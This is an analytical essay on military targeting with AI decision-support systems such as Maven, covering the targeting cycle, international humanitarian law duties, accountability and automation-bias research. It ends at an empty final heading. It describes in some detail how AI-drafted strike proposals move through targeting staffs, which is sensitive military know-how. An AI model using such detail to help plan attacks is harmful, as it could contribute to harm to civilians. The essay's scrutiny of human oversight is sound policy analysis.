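# Meaningful human judgment when AI drafts the decision: military targeting and the test of a real approval

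## How an AI-drafted strike proposal reaches the person who approves it

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding what to attack it with, and checking the result afterwards. In a large armed force, staffs of intelligence analysts, planners, weapons specialists and lawyers prepare a case, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Over the past decade, AI software has taken over a growing part of the preparation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System among the systems that armed forces have adopted, and add that China is experimenting with its own. Such a system gives the commander a draft, which is a proposed decision together with the options, evidence and reasons that the software has selected. The approver is the person who must authorise the draft before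 it takes effect.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His promise is that a person will give the approval, but how much that person knows and thinks about beforehand depends on the earlier steps in preparing the proposal, where most of the software is used.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

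A decision-support system is software that analyses information and proposes or drafts a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had an autonomous mode that engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch it on. Public descriptions of Maven include no such mode. Palantir, which builds Maven, says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

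Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They think this omission rests on the mistaken assumption that a system that only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact.

In practice, a single click can separate decision support from an autonomous weapon. Rozouvan's *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes describes an example Palantir gave in May 2026, in which software sends a message over a military data link straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. By the definitions above, this is still decision support, because people approve the target and release the weapon. If they do so without exercising real judgment, the system still counts as decision support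 but differs little from an autonomous weapon.

### One target through the cycle

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, describes a cycle of six overlapping phases. A commander sets objectives. Staff develop and rank targets, specialists match weapons to them and estimate the effects, and the commander decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage to inform the next round. For planned air strikes, the cycle takes about 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day.

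In an invented case, missiles fired from a stretch of coast keep hitting merchant ships, and a satellite photographs a warehouse in a port town there with three long trucks beside it. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, makes the first proposal. On Maven, this appears as a yellow box around the trucks on an analyst's screen, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The label is a guess that the analyst has to confirm or reject, and there is good reason to check it carefully. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeated in 2026, put Maven's rate of correct identification at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this field, and current models may do much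 better.

Before the warehouse with the three trucks can become a target, analysts open an electronic folder on it and work out what the building does for the enemy's missile force, how badly its loss would hurt the enemy, and how soon the enemy could replace it. Maven combines imagery, intercepts and existing military databases on one map; at US Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. At this stage a person accepts a description of the building, "missile store, in use", and everything later in the cycle depends on it. A commander who sees a high risk that the description is wrong, or that the building also has a civilian use, can ask the intelligence agencies for a second look. This is optional because the agencies could not give every target a second look.

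The next step is validation, in which a board checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire. The staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs at several headquarters keeping target lists in spreadsheets and slides, so one office can keep working from an old list after another has moved a building to the no-strike list. Shared software prevents this mistake by keeping a single record, but an error in that record then reaches everybody.

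Staff revise the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm in light of each other. Weaponeers, who match munitions to targets, work out what would wreck the warehouse, and trained estimators work out what each option would do to the people nearby. If a block of flats is thirty metres away, a large bomb at night might kill eight residents, while a smaller one at midday might kill two but be more likely to leave some missiles intact. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could do the job, with time to strike, distance and fuel for each. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably do the weaponeering for air strikes and would leave that to experienced people.

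In planned targeting, the commander then usually decides on a prioritised list of targets, approving, rejecting or amending the list after a briefing on the reasons for it. An air-planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, so the warehouse is one entry among many. If the expected civilian harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. *JP 3-60* also rules out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" where a strike may kill civilians, so a low casualty estimate cannot authorise the strike by itself.

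Once a person approves a strike, software speeds up delivery of the order. For artillery, Maven sends the target data and fire orders directly to the firing units. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early version, used in a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers agreed with the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The people carrying out a strike must also make their own checks, because the trucks may have left or a school bus may have parked in their place. Afterwards, analysts use new sensor data on the warehouse to judge whether it needs a second strike. Maven stores these assessments, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it can turn them into a new target list within minutes.

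If the trucks start their engines, the staff switch to what doctrine calls dynamic targeting and do the same work in whatever time remains. The legal standard stays the same, but the folder may contain less information.

### What language models added

Maven began in 2017 as a project for sorting drone video, and its core functions predate chatbots. It gained large language models after Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists assistants that users can question, tools for working through uploaded documents, and a way to build new functions without programming. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the project, has said that language models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

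A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that Maven can go through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander then clicks to select one. Neither official specified which of these tasks the language model does and which older software does, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples from the war with Iran.

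Accounts conflict on Claude's role in ranking targets. Klare writes that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which draws on the journalist Shashank Joshi, says that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mostly helps the other modules work together.

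The claim that matters most to an approver, that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike, has the least support. Air Force Times reported it without naming a source. Six months later, in September 2026, Stanley listed legal advice among the uses of AI that the department was exploring through pilot programmes, with people staying in the process, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). That is only weak evidence against the earlier report, because Stanley was talking about contracts and may have meant contract law. So far, the use of AI to draft summaries and courses of action is documented, but its use to rank targets and draft legal justifications is only reported.

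In a court filing, Stanley credited Maven with enabling US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and praised the efficiency made possible by a government version of Elon Musk's Grok model, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. These figures do not show what a model contributed to the case for any one target.

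A hypothetical example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways shows what a complete draft could contain. An AI system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each, and produces strike options on request. When the target is about to move, an analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in place. The system produces one, flags that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance of losing the target. They can see this trade-off because the software flagged it, but a draft that omitted it would look just as complete.

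### What the law asks of the approver

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The standard wording of these duties is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts all three duties.

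Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The warehouse is a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Deciding this mostly means checking whether missiles are in the building, which better intelligence can help establish. But someone still has to judge how much certainty is enough.

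The principle of proportionality forbids an attack that can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Estimators can use software to help estimate the harm, but harm and advantage have no common unit, so a person has to weigh, for example, harm to two residents of a block of flats against the destruction of a store of anti-ship missiles. Under US doctrine, the casualty estimate informs the commander's application of the principle.

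The duty to take precautions involves both checking and weighing. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Sending a drone for another look at the warehouse is checking, but deciding that another look would take too long because the trucks are about to leave is weighing.

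A draft can therefore go wrong in two ways, each requiring a different check. It may contain a false fact, which the approver can find only by going back to the evidence. It may also contain a judgment the software has already made about what matters more, for instance by ranking the night strike with the large bomb above the midday strike with the small one. Even if every fact in that draft is correct, the approver still has to decide whether eight deaths are too many.

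### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven bears on how much time there is for such work. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

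The figure has become less precise as people have repeated it. CSIS dates the result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes an interview in which Palantir's chief architect for Maven speaks of 2,000 "intelligence officers" reduced to 20. Probasco wrote only of staff members and gave no measure of "performance" for the comparison.

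The comparison shows a very large saving in labour, which is plausible. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. But the comparison does not show how many of the proposals were wrong, or how many wrong ones the 20 people caught. It is also between exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, and a cell that worked in a real war. The staffing figure cannot support CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or of judgment quality. It may even be evidence against that claim, since people who move data from one system to another by hand also read some of it and occasionally notice something odd.

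Commanders could use the hours they save to give the approver more time with each target, or to approve more targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to further cut the time and people in decision cycles among the risks of these systems. According to Probasco, Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, but in a real cell probably only a few of them would have the authority to approve a strike.

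In 72 seconds, an approver can read the warehouse's line on the list, glance at the image, and see the estimate of two deaths for the recommended option. The law leaves the approver to judge whether the missiles are still in the building and whether two deaths would be excessive. Answering either question properly would usually take longer than 72 seconds.

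## Why require human judgment if the machine is more accurate

Some people doubt that it is worth the time to look into the warehouse and weigh two deaths against a store of missiles. They argue that the aim is to have fewer wrongful deaths, and that software makes fewer targeting mistakes than people do, or soon will. In their view, a human reviewer adds new mistakes, or at least delay, so armed forces should cut back the review and drop it where the software is good enough.

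The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case of this kind, for autonomous weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) summarise it as the view that armies may use killer robots so long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting. Opponents concede much of this. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) wanted to forbid fully autonomous weapons, yet called human compliance with IHL "appallingly low" and accepted that machines may avoid mistakes and atrocities that people commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge. The same reasoning applies when AI drafts a strike for a human to approve, since it is not obvious why anyone should want an approver who makes the outcome worse.

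### Fewer wrongful deaths

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer wrongful deaths, because the software also changes the number of strikes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates fifty a day. Suppose, using invented error rates, that people get one target in ten wrong and the machine gets one in a hundred wrong. If the force strikes every target on both lists, the human list leads to 10 wrongful strikes in a year, and the machine's list of 18,250 targets leads to about 180.

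Even a target list without mistakes raises a problem. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot reach every target. Shereshevsky worries that armies will hold back less when they have so many lawful targets. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a related claim that even strictly lawful use of autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the law.

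So the aim should probably include sparing some people whom the law would allow a commander to kill. Better target recognition doesn't help them. A person might choose to spare them, but probably won't with 72 seconds and a list to clear.

### What the machine could be accurate about

Whether the warehouse held missiles is a question of fact, and someone may eventually find out. For such questions, it makes sense to ask whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, and Heyns rightly says that machines should be compared with people in the same situation, not with perfection. In Maven's old figures, the human analysts were more accurate, but they may no longer be better at recognising trucks.

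Proportionality has no such answer to check against. *Unreliable protection*, by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested how reliably people apply the principle. The researchers asked 289 academics who work on the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, neither the experts nor the officers agreed on a number, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The researchers had hoped that experts would supply the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan said they couldn't.

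A developer could still train a model to predict what a typical officer would say about the eight residents of the block of flats, and score it on how often it was right. That score would measure agreement with officers, and it would matter a lot which officers the developer picked.

The disagreement is also a problem for defenders of human judgment. If two commanders would give opposite answers about the same building, the residents' lives depend on who is on duty, while a machine would at least treat similar cases the same way. Heyns replies that consistency is not in itself a virtue, since genocide is consistent. Another reply is that somebody has to choose how much weight the machine gives to civilian lives, and a bad choice would affect every strike, not only those under one commander.

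Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, fears that decision-support systems will turn the proportionality assessment into arithmetic, as preset limits on expected civilian deaths already tend to do. Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's security programme, concludes from the experiment that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. On that view, a proportionality judgment is good if somebody reached it by considering the right things, which cannot be established by scoring the outputs.

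### Does a reviewer make things worse?

There is evidence for the claim that human review adds errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

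Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent, so the combination did worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the approver does.

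Those experiments mostly predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). In medicine, a 2026 randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) similarly found that AI helped doctors diagnose, but that doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

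A human with the final say can improve on a machine, but such cases are exceptions and nobody should count on them. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's advice outperformed the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements by about 10 per cent.

Accuracy scores of this kind don't quite settle the matter for strikes, because they give equal weight to rejecting a sound draft and catching an unsound one. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are unsound, and an approver rejects 6 of those 10 but also 20 of the 90 sound ones. The catch rate, the share of unsound drafts rejected, is 60 per cent, and the false-rejection rate, the share of sound drafts rejected, is 22 per cent. Right outcomes fall from 90 to 76, so the approver has made the system worse on a simple accuracy score, but the force carries out 4 wrongful strikes instead of 10.

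Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the 20 refusals do. The harm is serious if missiles from the warehouse sink a ship the next morning, but a strike on an empty depot can usually wait. The reasoning also covers only refusals. An approver who can amend the draft may replace the small bomb at midday with the large one at night, in which case the machine's advice would have been safer.

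As for delay, the philosopher Robert Sparrow predicted in *Killer Robots* (2007) that combat would become so fast that a human operator would be a disadvantage. That is plausible for an incoming missile, but much less so for a planned air strike, where ten more minutes of thought add little to a three-day cycle. An army that wants a thousand decisions an hour creates much of the time pressure itself.

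The accuracy argument is therefore strongest for tasks that have a checkable answer and that the machine does better than people. It supports taking people off those tasks more than it supports cutting the total time they spend. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, but this finding was exploratory, and other features of the experiments may explain it. In the warehouse case, people might spend less time looking for trucks in photographs and more time considering the block of flats.

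### Who answers for a wrong strike

Sparrow's main argument would stand even if the machine were more accurate. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, because its software calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers could not have predicted this, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Nobody can justly be blamed, which is known as the responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and that grieving relatives have a right to know who that person is and what the reasons were. The worry extends to decision support. A pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile relies on a classification the computer has already made. If the classification is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to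 blame.

Simpson and Müller deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that the officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings, just as a warlord who arms children is responsible for what they do. Some deaths will still be nobody's fault. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame. For Simpson and Müller, the important questions are whether the standard was high enough and whether the risk is fair to those who bear it.

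This seems ethically right, but criminal law may not enforce it. Superiors are liable only if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that commanders of fully autonomous weapons would escape liability in most cases.

When AI drafts a strike, the gap appears to close because a person always signs the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to doubt this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it.

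Elish's example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipes, and others had designed a control room that misled the operators. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working from bad information that they had no easy way to correct. An approver is in much the same position when the AI's draft leaves out the block of flats.

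An approval is nominal if the approver would have given it whether or not the draft was sound. Such an approval is arguably worse than none, because it stops no bad strikes but gives investigators someone to blame. That takes pressure off the people who bought the software, set the pace and decided how long a review should last. Without an approver, the blame would fall directly on those people, which is where Simpson and Müller would put it.

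When approvers have the time, evidence and standing to say no, the threat of blame can make them check more carefully, and requiring their signature keeps someone in place who may one day refuse. For approvers without these, the threat of blame changes who suffers after a bad strike but does little to prevent one.

### The law and the person who decides

Legal duties in attack fall on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes compliance with international humanitarian law, holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. This would mean that a commander cannot leave the judgment to a machine, however accurate it is.

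But people can fulfil a duty with help, and commanders already rely on blast models that they could not build themselves. The research institute SIPRI (2023) reported that states seem to agree that IHL does not forbid using autonomous functions to support, inform and even implement parts of these judgments. States also seem to agree that there is a limit, but have not said where it is. So the legal argument establishes who must decide much better than it establishes how much of the thinking that person must do. It also depends on current law, which states could change.

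### Dignity

Heyns's objection to killing by machine would hold even if the machine made no mistakes. On this view, even a combatant who may lawfully be killed is entitled to have a human being consider whether the killing is necessary. Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death sentence, where the legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge looks at the individual case. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends this argument to critics of the weapons on tactical grounds, as less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than complaints about accuracy.

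*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* raises the obvious objection. An officer must take a position to stop mass atrocities, and can send either well-behaved soldiers or machines that are even better at telling fighters from civilians. If the officer sends the soldiers out of respect for the enemy's dignity, more civilians may die, and they have dignity too. The paper concludes that protecting the civilians comes first, so dignity can require using the machines. This objection is strong if the machines really are better and there is no third option, but much weaker if the officer could have both the better machine and a person who thinks about its proposal.

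*Robots and Respect* supports a ban on the weapons but concedes that the theoretical case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained. Whatever dignity requires, glancing at a machine's recommendation and clicking to approve it can hardly meet that requirement.

### A second pair of eyes

Another argument for human judgment is that it helps reduce wrongful deaths. People and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone because their mistakes differed.

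If one draft in ten is unsound and a reviewer catches seven in ten of those, the number of bad drafts that get through falls from ten in a hundred to three. But this assumes that the reviewer is as likely to spot the machine's mistakes as any others. An approver who sees only the draft tends to miss whatever it leaves out, and people often rely too much on a machine's advice. A second machine, built differently and using other sensors, might also check the drafts better than a person would. So this argument for human review holds only while people see things that the available machines do not.

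### Judgment on each strike or earlier

Not all of these arguments support a human review of every strike. If the concern is that someone should be responsible, it may be enough to hold people responsible for earlier decisions, such as how to test the software, what error rate to accept and whether to deploy it. Only Sparrow's point that relatives want the reasons for a particular death requires someone to have considered that death.

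The legal argument much more strongly supports requiring human judgment for the individual attack, since proportionality and precautions depend on facts that change, such as whether the trucks are still there. *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, says that human input at earlier phases cannot substitute for control during the attack itself. Heyns is less strict and wants deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily at each release of force. One careful decision could then cover four missiles aimed at the same warehouse, but hardly four hundred buildings that nobody had looked at separately, because the objection to the mandatory death sentence would apply again. Several people could share the deliberation, as long as it addresses the particular case.

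Human review is easiest to ration when its purpose is to catch errors. Someone can confirm weeks ahead that a building is a hospital, and reviewers can spend their time on the drafts where review is most likely to find an error.

Commanders and governments can also set limits in advance. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored a rule under which strikes prepared with decision-support systems would be presumptively unlawful once civilian harm passed a fixed threshold. This would add a number to the proportionality test, but only as a ceiling. If the ceiling were five deaths, the rule would count against the night strike on the warehouse, but a person would still have to decide whether two deaths at midday are too many.

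## Over-reliance and under-reliance on machine advice

Someone deciding whether two deaths are too many usually starts from the software's output, and how much they add to it depends on how they treat a machine's advice. Automation bias means relying on that advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants. Lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI mostly fear automation bias and expect approvers to accept the machine's recommendations without real scrutiny. Shereshevsky objects that scholars rarely offer evidence for this claim, yet repeat it so often that it may become conventional wisdom.

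Over-reliance and under-reliance both depend on how accurate the machine is, so an approval rate alone cannot establish either. An approver who accepts 99 drafts in 100 may be judging well if the refused draft is the only bad one, while an approver who accepts only 60 may be judging badly if those 60 include the bad drafts.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, as when an approver accepts the label "missile store, in use" a week after the last missile left the warehouse. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the software doesn't flag the block of flats next door and the approver doesn't look for one.

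Much of the early research concerned aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a usually reliable aid that warned them of events, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to warn of an event, the students using it often missed it, while those without the aid mostly noticed it.

Researchers have proposed three main causes of over-reliance. First, accepting the output takes less effort than checking it. Second, people tend to do less when they share a task, and they may treat the software as a colleague who has already checked. This mistake is easy to make on a targeting staff, where an analyst, a validation board and a lawyer may also have checked. Third, people learn to trust a system that is usually right.

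Better software may not solve over-reliance, because people learn to trust what is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An approver who checks the evidence behind fifty drafts and finds nothing wrong may decide that checking is a waste of time and skip it for the fifty-first.

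A more accurate system can lead to fewer bad strikes even if its approvers become careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system gets ten drafts in a hundred wrong and its approvers catch seven of them, so three bad strikes go ahead. A better system gets one in a hundred wrong, but its approvers catch only a tenth of the bad drafts, so 0.9 bad strikes go ahead per hundred drafts. The approvers now stop almost no bad strikes, though, and if the force uses the better system to produce four times as many drafts, the bad strikes rise to 3.6, more than the first system's three.

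In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and traced these errors to attention. People with several things to do look less often at the raw information behind an automated display, and sometimes look at it without taking it in. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. One of the military experiments below gives some reason to question that conclusion.

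### Patriot and Vincennes

Air defence provides a well-known example of over-reliance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The operators let a wrong classification stand, but Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so the operators' trust in the machine explains only part of what happened.

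In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment. "Aversion" may be too strong a word for this, because the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. That looks more like misreading a display under stress than distrusting a computer.

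Under-reliance on machine advice can cause mistaken deaths when the advice is not to fire. The crew of the Vincennes overrode information that pointed against firing, and an approver who dismissed a software warning that the block of flats is occupied would be making the same kind of error. When the machine instead proposes a strike and a person refuses without good reason, the force usually loses a target and nobody dies by mistake.

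### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

We can't tell from accidents like these how often people follow or reject a machine's advice, because investigators only look at cases that ended badly. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure this with 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had to use features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

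In each round the participant gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In the control rounds the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. The advice was randomly right or wrong, each about half the time, but the participants had no way of knowing this.

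People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, which was the main measure. Random advice disagrees with a first answer about half the time, so people probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. The average participant did little better than chance in practice, getting 2.65 of the 5 aircraft right when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task are not obviously wrong to defer this often to something that has "undergone extensive testing and training".

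Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that reliance on the AI rises and then falls as a person's background in AI increases. They measured background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

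The curve is real but shallow, and its right-hand end is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people in the sample answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also doesn't always indicate automation bias, because someone who drops a wrong answer for correct advice has used the machine well. A more useful finding on automation bias is that, among participants who had done poorly during practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

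Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right switched in about 20 per cent of rounds when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. People who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, and people with low practice scores paid little attention to how the AI was described. This fits the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust a machine. That is a problem for approvers, because the commander who signs off a strike is rarely the person best at reading satellite images.

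Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. The cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of the rounds analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

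Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, predicts that the public would follow it 18.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and cadets 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1). The cadets' odds of following a wrong AI were about 60 per cent lower than the public's.

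The cadets also rightly gave weight to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Among the young people in the public sample, the description of the adviser had no significant effect.

Kahn and colleagues also report that rejecting correct advice, at 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets, was far more common than accepting wrong advice. The result is doubtful because the cadet analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, though they write that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in 44 per cent of them. That makes about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis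 covers 516. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

The practice scores support this too. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice should have contradicted them in perhaps 60 of those rounds. Yet the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. Time pressure would make first answers worse, but hardly by that much. The count of automation bias doesn't have this problem, since nobody can switch to wrong advice without first disagreeing with it.

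The cadets were less gullible than the public, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets took it three years later. Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training could still be justified, because they were concerned with attention over long periods, and the cadets finished the entire survey in a median of twelve minutes.

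### Approving a strike

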